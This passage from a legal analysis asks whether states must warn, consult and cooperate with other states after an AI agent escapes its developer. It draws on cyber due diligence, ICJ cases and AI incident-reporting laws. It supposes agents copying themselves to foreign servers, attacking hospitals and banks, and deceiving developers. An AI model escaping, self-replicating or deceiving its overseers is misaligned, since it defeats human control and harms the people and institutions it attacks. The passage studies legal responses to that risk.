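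The precautionary principle is the step most open to challenge, since Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact legal scope. Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate, not a duty to warn. A government could regulate AI well and still not tell anyone when an agent escaped. Still, it would be odd to require states to guard against a catastrophe that may never happen but let them stay silent about a danger to life that they know already exists.

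The right to life does not cover the stolen customer records, and it covers the idle copies of the AI system only if they threaten somebody's life. The right to privacy might cover medical files, but applying it to people abroad raises the same difficulty.

### Which governments treat cyber due diligence as binding

The Council of Europe counts 35 states and two international organisations that have published statements on how international law applies to computer networks. The *Due diligence* page of the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference work, collects what many of them have said about a state's duty to act against harmful cyber operations from its territory. The statements mostly concern hackers, not AI.

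Most governments that take a clear position treat this duty as binding. They include Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland. The African Union took the same view in January 2024, broadening support that had come mostly from Europe.

Several of these governments require "serious adverse consequences" for the other state, which appears to be a higher threshold than the Commission's "significant" harm. The harm need not be physical. The Netherlands says so expressly, and the Czech Republic gives the example of attacks with serious effects on its healthcare facilities. The locked hospital would therefore qualify, but the idle copies probably would not, since Denmark, for example, excludes inconvenience and minor disruption.

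The main doubters are the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* needed for a general obligation of due diligence. The United Kingdom argued in the same year that states had called due diligence a non-binding norm, which showed that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule in cyberspace. Canada expects states to act against malicious operations but said in 2022 that it was still studying whether the law requires it. Singapore has asked for more clarity about what practical requirements, "if any", due diligence would involve.

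China's 2021 statement is hard to classify. It says that no state "shall" knowingly allow its territory to be used for cyber activities that undermine "national security or interests". "Shall" suggests an obligation, and "interests" is much broader than "rights".

New Zealand was not convinced in 2020 that a cyber-specific duty existed. It may no longer hold that view, because its foreign ministry revised the due diligence part of its statement in June 2025, according to MFAT's *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025). Thailand and South Korea also published positions in 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025).

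The British argument assumes that cyberspace needs a rule of its own. *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, an earlier article by Coco and de Souza Dias, criticises the "all-or-nothing" debate in which states either have agreed to a special cyber rule or have no obligation. If a general duty already covers everything that happens on a state's territory, states do not need to agree on it again for each new technology. Canada adds that agreeing to voluntary norms does not prevent states from recognising a binding rule. The American objection is harder to answer because it questions the general duty itself.

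In 2020 Israel warned against borrowing from environmental law, arguing that a state usually controls or at least oversees an environmentally dangerous activity, such as a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. This describes a criminal gang using hijacked computers fairly well. But a large AI developer is a known company at a known address, and its government can regulate it much as it regulates a power plant. Israel's distinction therefore supports a stricter duty for the state where an AI agent originated, at least until the agent has spread beyond that state's reach.

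Many national statements also refer to "malicious" or "wrongful" operations, terms that fit poorly when nobody directed the AI agent to act. Norway's statement fits better because it applies due diligence wherever hazardous activities risk causing harm across borders, "regardless of the nature of the activity". Costa Rica goes furthest, holding that the no-harm rule covers lawful activities and non-physical harm, including harm done through computers.

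### Which governments mention a warning

A government can accept due diligence in cyberspace without accepting that it must warn anyone. Five of the statements in the Cyber Law Toolkit deal with passing information to the victim.

| State | Position on informing the victim |
|---|---|
| Austria (2024) | A state that is or should be aware of the activity must, at a minimum, inform the injured state |
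| Costa Rica (2023) | Notifying the victim state is an example of diligent behaviour |
| Czech Republic (2024) | Due diligence "might encompass" a duty to inform and cooperate when harm crosses a border |
| Estonia (2021) | Warning is one of the measures a state could take, depending on the incident |
| Italy (2021) | The state of origin should share relevant information, but has no general international obligation to do so |

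Only Austria states a firm duty, and its reference to the "injured" state suggests that something must already have happened to that state. Italy accepts that due diligence is binding but denies that it includes a general duty to share information. Five conflicting statements are not enough to establish a customary duty to warn of cyber operations.

A lawyer could still argue that the duty to warn is implicit in what the other governments accept. Most of them say that a state must take all reasonable or feasible measures to stop the harm. If officials know which foreign hospital an agent is attacking, few measures would be more reasonable than telling the hospital's government. This argument depends more on the facts of the incident than on a special rule about warnings, and it is stronger when a warning would let the victim stop the attack.

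### The Tallinn Manual on warning potential victims

The Tallinn Manual 2.0, published in 2017, restates the international law on cyber operations. It was written by a group of legal experts convened by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. It is not binding, but governments often refer to it. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, the experts agreed unanimously that due diligence is a legal obligation in cyberspace.

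Rule 7 of the manual, on which Ireland bases part of its position, requires a state to take all feasible measures to end cyber operations that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences for it. The rule does not mention warnings. But suppose the state of origin cannot stop an agent attacking a Belgian bank, while the bank's engineers could block it if they knew which password it was using. Telling Belgium would then be a feasible way to end the operation.

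Potential victims are in a weaker position, because the experts did not think that due diligence includes a general duty of prevention. If the agent may attack a Dutch bank next week, the Netherlands would have to argue that the attacks are all part of one continuing operation. Ireland says that a state aware of an identifiable risk must take reasonable steps to prevent or reduce serious harm to another state, which would give the Netherlands a better argument. However, Ireland's example involves people who "intend" to carry out harmful activities, and an AI company usually has no such intention.

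### Why the United Nations norms work in the wrong direction

United Nations talks on cyber security have kept international law separate from voluntary norms, as UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security International law* (2026) explains. In 2015 states endorsed eleven voluntary norms. Under one, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful cyber acts. *A UN Effect* (Pawlak, 2026) notes that the norms also include responding to requests for assistance. The norms carry political weight, but a state does not break international law merely by ignoring them.

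In most of this system, the affected state gives notice first. The UN's group of governmental experts said in 2021 that an affected state should notify the state from which the activity comes, which should then acknowledge the message. National statements follow the same pattern. The Netherlands describes how it might ask another country to shut down servers used to attack it. Japan gives the example of a state that has a duty to act after receiving a credible notification from another state. Even the United States, which doubts the general obligation, says that a state "must" take reasonable steps once notified of harmful activity from its territory.

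This order makes sense for ransomware, because the victim sees a demand for money on its screens, while the government of the country the attack came from may not know that a gang is using a server there. In an AI emergency, the developer is likely to find out first, from its own logs, and its government may hear soon afterwards. The firm whose files the agent has read may never notice, and neither may the owner of a server holding an idle copy of the agent. Victims who are unaware of the harm cannot send a notice or ask for help, so the state of origin could wait indefinitely for a request.

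A more useful norm among the eleven encourages states to report software weaknesses responsibly and share information on how to fix them. If an agent spreads through an unknown flaw in a common program, the state of origin could follow this norm by telling other governments about the flaw. That would protect many of them, and the state would not need a list of targets or have to admit that an agent had escaped. It would not help if the agent was using stolen passwords.

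States could change the norms. The Government of Ireland's *International law and cyberspace* records that the latest round of UN talks ended in July 2025 with a consensus report and a permanent mechanism for further discussion. The state of origin could use the UN's directory of cyber contact points to send a warning as easily as a victim could use it to send a complaint, but none of the eleven norms specifically calls for such a warning.

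## When does a state know enough to owe a warning?

A state can only warn others about a danger it knows of, so every form of the duty to warn depends on what the state knew or should have known, and when.

Suppose an AI agent has left its developer's servers. If the developer has phoned the ministry to report it, the ministry has actual knowledge. If two foreign governments have emailed the ministry about attacks from the developer's network and nobody has opened the emails, the ministry has constructive knowledge, because a reasonable government would have read them. If the only sign is an anonymous online claim that a laboratory has "lost" a model, the ministry has only a suspicion, which may justify calling the laboratory but hardly justifies alerting dozens of countries.

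### The Srebrenica judgment

The fullest judicial treatment of these distinctions comes from a genocide case that Bosnia brought against the government in Belgrade. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces, which had close political, military and financial links with Belgrade, captured Srebrenica, an enclave in eastern Bosnia, and killed thousands of its men and boys. The International Court of Justice (2007) considered separately whether Belgrade had been an accomplice and whether it had failed to prevent the killings.

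To be an accomplice, a state must have helped with full knowledge of the crime. The court did not find such knowledge proved, because the Bosnian Serbs had decided to kill the men only shortly before they did so, and nobody had conclusively shown that Belgrade knew of the decision. The duty to prevent genocide requires less knowledge. It arises "at the instant that the State learns of, or should normally have learned of" a serious risk. Serbia had therefore breached the duty even though its leaders may not have been certain that genocide was coming.

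The evidence of what those leaders knew was indirect. Carl Bildt, the European Union's negotiator, met President Slobodan Milošević in Belgrade on 14 July and pressed him to get aid workers into Srebrenica. The American general Wesley Clark later testified that Milošević told him he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, "not to do this", though Milošević denied saying so. The leaders also knew how deep the hatred in the area was. The court concluded that a serious risk of genocide must have been clear to Belgrade.

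By that standard, a government might have to act before a forensic report confirmed that an AI agent had escaped. It might know that a developer had abruptly disconnected a data centre, that the developer's agents had broken out of earlier tests, and that a foreign electricity company had reported strange logins from the developer's network. None of these facts proves an escape, but together they could well show a serious risk of one.

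The court also held that a state cannot defend its inaction by proving that its efforts would have failed. A government therefore could not excuse its silence by arguing that foreign engineers would have been unable to stop the agent. Whether action would have worked does matter for compensation, however. Bosnia received only a declaration that Serbia had broken the law, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian action would have averted the genocide. A state seeking money for a missed warning would likewise have to show that the warning would have prevented the loss, which would be fairly easy if changing one password would have kept the agent out.

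### How far the reasoning carries beyond genocide

The judges tried to confine their reasoning to the Genocide Convention, saying that they were not setting out a general doctrine for every duty of prevention. They also declined to decide whether states have a general duty to stop others from violating international law. Forlati, in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, observes that the court refrained from elaborating on even the duty to prevent genocide and limited responsibility to manifest breaches. The *Joint declaration of Judges Shi and Koroma* accepts that a state must act on a danger of which it "is or should be aware", but adds that a breach requires a clear missed opportunity to act.

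There are still good reasons to apply the knowledge standard more widely. Besson treats "knew or should have known" as a normal part of due diligence, because the standard measures a state against what a reasonable state would have done. Austria uses similar words in its position on cyber operations. But Besson also notes that the court does not always consider constructive knowledge, as in *Nicaragua*. She cites *Corfu Channel* in support of constructive knowledge, but the case is weaker authority than it looks because the judges inferred that Albania actually knew about the mines.

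The wording of article 17 is another obstacle, because the emergency duty begins when a state learns of the emergency, which most naturally means actual knowledge. If an affected state could prove only that the state of origin should have known, it would do better to argue that the state of origin failed to take reasonable care to prevent harm, and that reasonable care included finding out about the emergency and passing on a warning.

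The court's rule on when a breach occurs is harder to apply to AI. Under that rule, a state that did nothing about a risk of genocide has not broken its duty to prevent genocide if none takes place. Besson explains that courts treat some duties of prevention, such as a duty to assess a project's risks, as "procedural", and that a state can breach these without any harm occurring. Critics consider this distinction unhelpful. If it stands, a duty to notify looks procedural, so a government could breach it by keeping quiet about an escaped agent that never damaged anything.

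### Whose knowledge counts as the state's

A private company's knowledge is not automatically its government's. International law attributes to a state the conduct of its own organs, and of private parties that exercise governmental powers or act on the state's instructions or under its control. An engineer at a private laboratory who sees an AI agent escape normally falls into none of these categories. The state may therefore know nothing of the escape, even if the best evidence of it is on a server in the state's capital.

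Besson describes due diligence as a middle way between holding a state responsible for everything its people do and holding it responsible for none of it. The state is responsible for its own negligence when its institutions fail to control that conduct. In an AI emergency, that means asking what officials did to find out about the escape and how they responded.

The situation is different if a government agency is running the agent, or if a state's AI testing institute sees the agent escape during an evaluation. Its staff are then observing on the state's behalf, much as Albania's coastal lookouts were.

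A state also seems to count as knowing about a danger even if the responsible minister has not heard of it. International law treats the organs of a province or federal unit as organs of the whole state. If a developer reports an escaped agent to an emergency office in California, the United States arguably knows about it, even if nobody in Washington does. A passage in the Srebrenica judgment supports this reading. Serbia's foreign minister had reportedly said that the intelligence services knew where Mladić was hiding but did not tell the authorities who could arrest him. The International Court of Justice gave some weight to this and similar information, and found that Serbia had failed to cooperate with the war crimes tribunal. That passage concerns an arrest, but a court would probably be little more lenient if a government office received an AI warning and failed to pass it to the officials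 who could act on it.

### When only the developer has the logs

Logs, the records of what an agent did, may be the only proof that it escaped, but they may not last long. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission warns in its guidance that signs of a coming incident are often scattered, short-lived and easily overwritten by the time the company notices the incident. A government that waits a week to ask for the logs may find that the important ones are gone.

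If the company keeps the logs to itself, the government has no actual knowledge, and an affected state has to argue that the government should have known. That argument depends largely on whether anything prompted officials to ask. A ministry that receives a detailed foreign complaint and doesn't contact the developer can hardly plead ignorance. If it promptly demands the logs and the company lies convincingly, it has a good defence, at least until other evidence contradicts the company.

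The affected state may still struggle to prove that the other state knew enough to owe a warning. It could ask to rely on circumstantial evidence, as Britain did against Albania in the 1949 Corfu Channel case, because the direct evidence is under the other state's jurisdiction. But Albania had lookout posts within sight of the minefield, whereas a government may have no more access to a private company's servers than the victim does.

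### Whether a state must create a way of finding out

If a state owes a warning only when it knows of a danger, a government could avoid the duty by making sure nobody reports dangers to it. Constructive knowledge, which treats a state as knowing what it should have known, partly fixes this, but only if a reasonable government would have had some means of learning about the danger. This limit is the basis for the argument that due diligence obliges states to set up reporting channels.

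The argument has a solid basis in the prevention articles, whose commentary already calls for monitoring and early warning systems. The Srebrenica judgment refers to "all means reasonably available", which easily covers a telephone line on which developers must report an escape. Because the required care rises with the danger, a country with several companies building the most powerful AI systems would have to do more than a country with none.

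The objection is that this turns a duty to warn into a duty to monitor, which states did not obviously accept when they accepted a duty to warn. The court in *Corfu Channel* refused to presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, and a general duty to monitor would in effect restore that presumption. Monitoring AI developers properly might mean reading their internal messages or putting inspectors in their offices. Few governments have the engineers to do this, and some that do would use the access to spy on people. When states wanted each other to monitor disease, they wrote the obligation into the International Health Regulations, which suggests they did not think general international law already required it.

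On Besson's account, due diligence cannot impose a disproportionate burden. Requiring developers to report an escape is a light burden, because companies monitor their own systems, as they would want to anyway, and the state only has to receive the reports and be ready to act on them. It therefore seems fair to expect such a rule from any state that hosts advanced AI developers. Continuous government access to private logs is much more intrusive, and there is little evidence of a customary duty to arrange it.

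If only actual knowledge counted, states would also have an incentive to stay ignorant. A state with a good reporting law would hear of more incidents than one that deliberately avoided finding out, so it would owe more warnings and be more likely to break the law.

### The laws that bring AI incidents to a government

The European Union and two American states have created reporting channels of this kind. The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The details are in a code of practice, whose text is set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code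 of Practice* (2025).

California's law, SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", which train the most powerful models. New York's RAISE Act is similar but not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and on 27 March 2026 signed amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

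| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must foreign governments be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No duty to tell governments outside the EU |
| EU code of practice, Commitment 9 | The model's known or reasonably suspected role in (a) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, (b) a serious cybersecurity breach, (c) a death, or (d) other serious harm | (a) 2 days, (b) 5 days, (c) 10 days, (d) 15 days, each from awareness of the model's involvement | The same | No duty to tell governments outside the EU |
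| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report an appropriate authority such as the police | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A "critical safety incident" that the developer determines or reasonably believes has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or for the 24-hour report an appropriate authority | No |

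The California deadlines come from the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces. For New York, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms the 72 hours, and PolicyRisk summarises the 24-hour exception and when the 72 hours start.

The code of practice fits an escaped agent best. Its definition of "cybersecurity breach" expressly includes a model copying itself out of secure storage, so a company would have to report idle copies on foreign servers even if they had harmed nobody. California's definition is narrower in this respect, since loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly's analysis describes as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agent that spread without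 deceiving or injuring anyone might not be reportable in California.

None of these deadlines suits an emergency that develops in hours. A company could comply with the code by reporting on the fifth day that its model had copied itself abroad. If the government then warned other states within the hour, it would arguably satisfy article 17, because it had only just learned of the escape, but the affected states would still have lost five days. They could complain that a state that gives its companies so long to report has not taken reasonable care, and this complaint would be stronger against California's fifteen-day deadline.

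The required contents of the reports are more useful. The first report under the code must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response, and include the company's recommendations to the authorities. It does not need a full analysis of the cause. According to IRMI, New York will ask for the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the model was in internal use. The public will also be able to file reports, so an outside researcher could alert the state if a developer did not.

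After that, no rule requires the information to be sent abroad. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a yearly report from the Office of Emergency Services to the state legislature, starting in 2027, which may help lawmakers but won't help a foreign hospital. An American developer that has signed the European code could also have to tell Brussels about an escaped model ten days before its deadline for telling California. The first officials to know would then be in Europe, and the code would not require them to inform anyone outside the EU.

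### How sure a state must be

The reporting laws can require a company to report without proof. Under the code, it is enough that the company suspects a link "with reasonable likelihood", and in New York a reasonable belief will be enough. These thresholds are close to the court's "serious risk", and they seem sensible for warnings between states too.

False alarms are dangerous, however. Unusual traffic from a developer's network might come from a security test that the foreign company ordered, or from a criminal using a customer's account. If a government announces an escape that never happened, other countries may block the developer's services, hospitals may disconnect working equipment, and officials may take the next warning less seriously. But if a warning comes late, foreign engineers lose hours they could have used to change passwords or repair the flaw.

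No single degree of certainty is right for every warning. A warning is worth sending if the probability that the danger is real, multiplied by the damage the warning would prevent, exceeds the cost of responding. If checking a power company's accounts costs $20,000 and would prevent $2 million of damage in a real attack, warning the company is worthwhile at any probability above 1 per cent. If a public alert would lead customers to abandon services worth $500 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage from a real danger, the probability has to exceed 50 per cent. These figures are invented and international law contains no such formula, but due diligence also depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm.

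A government can therefore act in stages. It can call the likely target while the evidence is still poor, and issue a general alert when it knows more. It can also say how confident it is, as states can under the nuclear treaty. Article 17 does not make a state liable for an honest warning that proves mistaken. If the first message separates what officials have confirmed from what they suspect, they can correct it later without much embarrassment.

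### Dangers that started in another country

A state may also detect an AI agent that it has no connection to. The agent might have escaped from a company in one country and be attacking hospitals in a second, while a security agency in a third watches the traffic. Dasgupta and Gupta ask whether the third state must warn anybody. They think it should have to, and that the law is moving in that direction.

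They start from *Corfu Channel* and argue that if Albania owed a warning because of what it knew, it should not matter whose territory the danger is in. Their examples are a state whose instruments detect a coming earthquake across the border and a state whose tracking stations show that two other countries' satellites may collide. The states at risk may lack the equipment to detect the danger themselves. Passing on the information does not infringe anyone's sovereignty, and withholding it could lead to deaths.

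They would make this an obligation *erga omnes*, one that a state owes to the international community as a whole. Any state, even one that the disaster did not strike, could then take action against a government that knew the disaster was coming and said nothing.

Some treaties already impose duties on states that have no connection to the source of a danger. The Law of the Sea Convention does this for marine pollution, and the International Health Regulations do it for some disease risks that governments find abroad. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to report at once any phenomenon they discover in space that could endanger astronauts. The Registration Convention requires states with tracking stations to help identify a space object that has caused damage, as far as feasible, but only if another state asks.

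Dasgupta and Gupta also rely on General Assembly resolutions. In 1986, after about twenty years of discussion, the Assembly adopted principles on remote sensing without a vote. They call on states to pass satellite data about natural disasters to the countries affected. Principles from 1992 call on states with tracking facilities to share what they know about any malfunctioning spacecraft that carries a nuclear power source.

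States and international bodies also have plenty of practice in sharing data about disasters. Seventeen space agencies belong to a charter that supplies satellite images after disasters, and they had activated it 962 times by April 2025. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the commission preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty agreed to give its seismic data to tsunami warning centres.

These examples show that states often share information with each other, but not that they believe they have to. The space agencies share their images under a voluntary arrangement. The nuclear treaty provides only that states "may" give notice of accidents outside its main duty. Several other treaties on the list, including those on industrial accidents and international rivers, place the duty to notify on the state where the emergency begins. These treaties are hard to use as evidence for a wider duty,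 because the governments that drafted them could have placed the duty on third states too and did not.

The Srebrenica judgment may be better support. The killings took place in Bosnia, yet Serbia had a duty to act because it knew of the risk and had influence over the killers. The court said the obligation falls on any party to the Genocide Convention that can help to restrain the crime "in any degree". A third state that can identify an agent's next target has some similar power to limit the harm. But the obligation came from a treaty, and the judges expressly refused to generalise it.

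Dasgupta and Gupta call the duty "emerging", acknowledge that no comprehensive treaty imposes it, and leave its enforcement for later work. They also leave open which disasters are serious enough and whether armed conflict counts. Their starting definition of a disaster requires a serious disruption of society with widespread human, material or environmental loss. That would cover an AI agent shutting down hospitals across a country, but not one copying a retailer's customer list.

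A duty to warn would fall mostly on the governments with the best intelligence services, which also have the most to lose from revealing what they can see. They would be hard to persuade, and a customary rule is unlikely to form while they treat each warning as a favour. For now, a third state that detects an escaped AI agent is probably free to stay silent, unless a particular treaty applies or the agent is attacking others from servers on its territory.

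## What must states do together after the warning?

When one government warns another about an escaped AI agent, the duty to consult gives the warned government a right to be heard on what happens next, but not a veto. The duty to cooperate requires both governments to work on containing the agent even while they disagree about the method.

### Lake Lanoux and the refusal of a veto

The classic ruling on consultation, the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), concerns a lake in the French Pyrenees. Its water flowed into the river Carol and on into Spain, where farmers used it for irrigation. In 1950 the French electricity company applied to dam the lake and divert its water through a power station towards the Atlantic. Spain objected, and the tribunal had to decide whether France would breach an 1866 boundary treaty by building the works without Spain's agreement.

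The tribunal held that France did not need Spain's consent. It reasoned that requiring consent would give Spain a "right of veto" over what France did on its own territory, and that only clear and convincing evidence could establish such a restriction. It found none in the treaty or in custom. The treaty did oblige France to notify Spain, but the tribunal thought this counted against Spain, because a separate duty to notify would have been unnecessary if France had needed Spain's consent.

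France still had to negotiate in good faith. According to the tribunal, a state fails to do so if it breaks off talks without justification, delays abnormally, ignores the agreed procedure, or systematically refuses to consider the other side's proposals and interests. France had to do more than take note of complaints. It had to satisfy Spain's interests, including those that were not legal rights, as far as it could while pursuing its own. France also could not avoid the procedure by announcing that Spain had nothing to fear, because a state that its neighbour's works could affect is the sole judge of its own interests. Such a state can insist on being notified if it has not been.

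The tribunal judged France partly by how much it had improved its offers. France first offered compensation, then offered to return some of the water, and in 1954 offered to return all of it through a tunnel. It later guaranteed at least 20 million cubic metres a year, and in March 1956 it offered to time the flow to suit Spanish irrigation. The Spanish delegation refused to discuss any scheme that diverted the lake. The tribunal found that France had done enough, but added that a state must give its partner's interests a reasonable place in the final plan even when the partner is intransigent.

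Spain lost the case but gained considerable oversight of the French works. The *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*, signed in July 1958, set up a commission of three French and three Spanish members to check that France returned the water. Spain could also name an official with free access to the installations at all times.

Suppose a state of origin wants to leave an escaped agent running on a domestic server for three hours because the agent's traffic shows where its copies are. Another state, whose companies the agent is probing, wants it switched off now. Under the reasoning in *Lake Lanoux*, the state of origin may decide, but it should be able to show that it took the objection seriously, for instance by blocking the agent's route to the other state's networks while it monitors the traffic.

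The award does not help a state whose plan would seriously harm its neighbour. Because France would return the water in full, the tribunal did not need to apply any principle against such harm. If waiting three more hours would let the agent shut down a foreign hospital, the no-harm rule may forbid the delay even if the two governments have consulted properly.

Spain had also complained that the works would give France the physical power to cut off the river. The tribunal replied that no rule forbids a state from acquiring the means to injure its neighbour, and that the law does not presume bad faith. By that reasoning, a government could not use consultation to stop another country from possessing powerful AI systems. But the tribunal also noted that nobody had clearly claimed the works carried an abnormal risk. A government whose leading developer has already lost control of several agents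 would find it harder to rely on that reasoning.

### What Uruguay did wrong in Pulp Mills

The *Pulp Mills* case shows how strictly a court may enforce consultation when a treaty spells out the steps. A 1975 treaty between Argentina and Uruguay set up a joint commission for the river Uruguay. A state planning works had to inform the commission. If the works might cause significant damage, it also had to notify the other state, which had 180 days to reply. If the other state objected, the two had another 180 days to negotiate.

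Argentina asked the International Court of Justice for an interim order to stop construction of the mills. The court refused in July 2006, according to its overview of the case, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*. Argentina later asked the court to have the one finished mill dismantled and to award compensation for losses in tourism and farming.

The International Court of Justice (2010) found that Uruguay had disregarded the whole procedure. Uruguay never gave the commission the information it had repeatedly requested. It approved the first mill on 9 October 2003 and notified Argentina only on 27 October. It then allowed building to start while the two governments were still negotiating. Uruguay argued that laying foundations was only preparatory, but the court treated it as part of construction.

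Uruguay also pointed out that the companies had told the commission about their plans. The court held that this could not replace information from the state. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a developer's email to a foreign hospital may save lives, but the developer's government may still have to warn the hospital's government.

An informal deal did not help Uruguay either. In 2004 the two foreign ministers had agreed on a different way to pass on information about the first mill. The court accepted that states may replace a treaty procedure by agreement, but Uruguay never sent the information it had promised, so it could not rely on the deal. Two governments could similarly agree by telephone to skip formal notes during an AI emergency, as long as they then sent the promised data.

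Uruguay won on the pollution claim by eleven votes to three, because the evidence did not show that the mill had harmed the river. The court explained that procedural and substantive duties are linked, since consultation helps to prevent damage, but that a state is responsible for each separately. Uruguay could therefore breach its duties to inform, notify and negotiate even if the mill caused no pollution.

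The remedy was a declaration that Uruguay had broken the law. The International Court of Justice refused to order the mill's removal because Uruguay had been free to build at its own risk once the talks failed in February 2006, and the mill had breached no substantive duty. It refused compensation for the same reasons. It also did not require Uruguay to promise not to repeat the breach, since courts presume that a state will not repeat conduct they have declared wrongful. But it held that both countries had to keep monitoring the mill through the commission, and later in 2010 their presidents agreed on a joint scientific programme to do so.

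The two cases differ on whether a state must hold off while talks continue. In *Lake Lanoux*, the tribunal said that a state need not suspend its plans during a dispute unless it has agreed to do so. In *Pulp Mills*, the court found such an obligation in the 1975 treaty. It added that the treaty fitted the general requirement of good faith, and that talks would have no purpose if one side acted before they ended. This leaves some doubt about whether states with no such treaty between them must also wait. Even so, a government would be unwise to let a developer restart an escaped model while still discussing the restart with the countries the model had attacked.

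### Costa Rica, Nicaragua and the plea of emergency

In December 2015 the International Court of Justice decided two cases together between Costa Rica and Nicaragua about the San Juan river, near their border. Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had dug channels and stationed troops on Costa Rican territory, and had dredged the river without properly assessing the effects or consulting. Nicaragua complained that Costa Rica had built a long road beside the river without an environmental assessment or notice.

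The court held that Nicaragua's channels and troops violated Costa Rica's sovereignty. The dredging did not carry a risk of significant harm across the border, so Nicaragua had no general duty to notify or consult about it. Costa Rica's road did carry such a risk, and Costa Rica had broken the law by not assessing that risk. The court saw no need to decide whether Costa Rica should also have notified and consulted Nicaragua, because those duties would have arisen only if an assessment had confirmed the risk.

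Nicaragua could not prove that the road had caused significant harm, so, like Argentina, it received only a declaration. Costa Rica had suffered damage on its own territory, and in 2018 the court ordered Nicaragua to pay it $378,890.59.

Costa Rica had argued that an emergency excused it from assessing the road, because Nicaraguan troops were nearby. The court was not persuaded, since the road would take several years to build and would reach only part of the area that Costa Rica said it might have to evacuate. The judges left open whether a genuine emergency could ever excuse a state from an assessment. A government with ten minutes to disconnect an AI agent would have a much stronger excuse than Costa Rica had, but not if it still cited the emergency six months later to avoid talks about the developer's next model.

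### The procedure in article 9

For states with no treaty, article 9 of the prevention articles is the most detailed guide to consultation. When talks begin, the states concerned must agree on a reasonable time frame for them, which might be several months for a factory but could be an hour for an AI agent, followed by another call. They must look for a solution that balances their interests fairly. Article 10 lists factors to weigh, including the degree of risk, the means of preventing harm, the importance of the activity, and how far each state is willing to share the costs of prevention.

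In *Pulp Mills*, Uruguay quoted article 9 as general international law to argue that a state may go ahead after failed talks if it takes the other state's interests into account. The court reached a similar result by interpreting the 1975 treaty, so its judgment does not confirm that article 9 is customary law.

Under Article 11, a state that has received no notice but has reasonable grounds to think it is at risk can ask the state of origin for an explanation and, if it disagrees with the answer, for consultations. During those talks it can ask for feasible precautions and, where appropriate, a suspension of the activity for a reasonable time. A state that had noticed attacks from a developer's network could use this procedure to request a pause in the developer's tests. But "where appropriate" leaves room for argument, and the state of origin would probably say that a pause was unnecessary.

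### Cooperation as a duty of its own

If two states consult and fail to agree, the duty to cooperate still requires them to keep exchanging information and managing the danger. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which hears disputes under the Law of the Sea Convention, has twice enforced this duty while declining to order the activity to stop.

In the *MOX Plant* case of 2001, Ireland asked the tribunal to stop the United Kingdom from opening a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium. The tribunal did not think the matter urgent enough to stop the plant in the short time before an arbitration panel took over. But it called cooperation a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution, under the Convention and general international law. It unanimously ordered the two countries to start consulting at once, exchange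 further information about the plant's possible effects, monitor the risks, and devise measures to prevent pollution.

The plant began operating later that month. The arbitration never produced a final ruling on whether Britain had cooperated properly, because the European Union's court held in 2006 that Ireland should have kept the dispute within the EU's legal system, and Ireland then withdrew its claim.

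The *Land Reclamation* case of 2003 had a more useful outcome. Malaysia asked the tribunal to halt Singapore's land reclamation in and around the Straits of Johor. The tribunal instead ordered the two countries to set up a group of independent experts to study the effects within a year and propose ways to deal with any harm. It also directed Singapore not to proceed in ways that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment. The experts reported in 2004, and the two governments settled the dispute the following year.

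The tribunal ordered cooperation in both cases before anyone had proved damage. The joint expert group seems especially suited to AI incidents, because neither government is likely to trust the other's account of what an agent did. A few engineers accepted by both sides could examine the logs and report what they found. They would have to finish within hours or days, though, whereas Singapore and Malaysia had a year.

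Both orders were temporary, and they concerned the sea, where a treaty already required cooperation. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice gave the duty a wider basis. It recognised that customary international law requires states to cooperate to protect the environment, even if they have joined no relevant treaty. Advisory opinions are not binding, but they carry great weight. The opinion would be direct authority for a duty to cooperate if an AI agent were releasing sewage into a border river, but a lawyer could use it only as an analogy if the agent were copying customer records.

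Article 4 of the prevention articles would also cover harm to people and property if the activity met the requirement of physical consequences. If the states concerned need an international organisation's help, the International Law Commission prefers them to ask together, but if one state refuses, the others must still ask. The organisation must respond only as far as its own rules require.

### Offers of help and the need for consent

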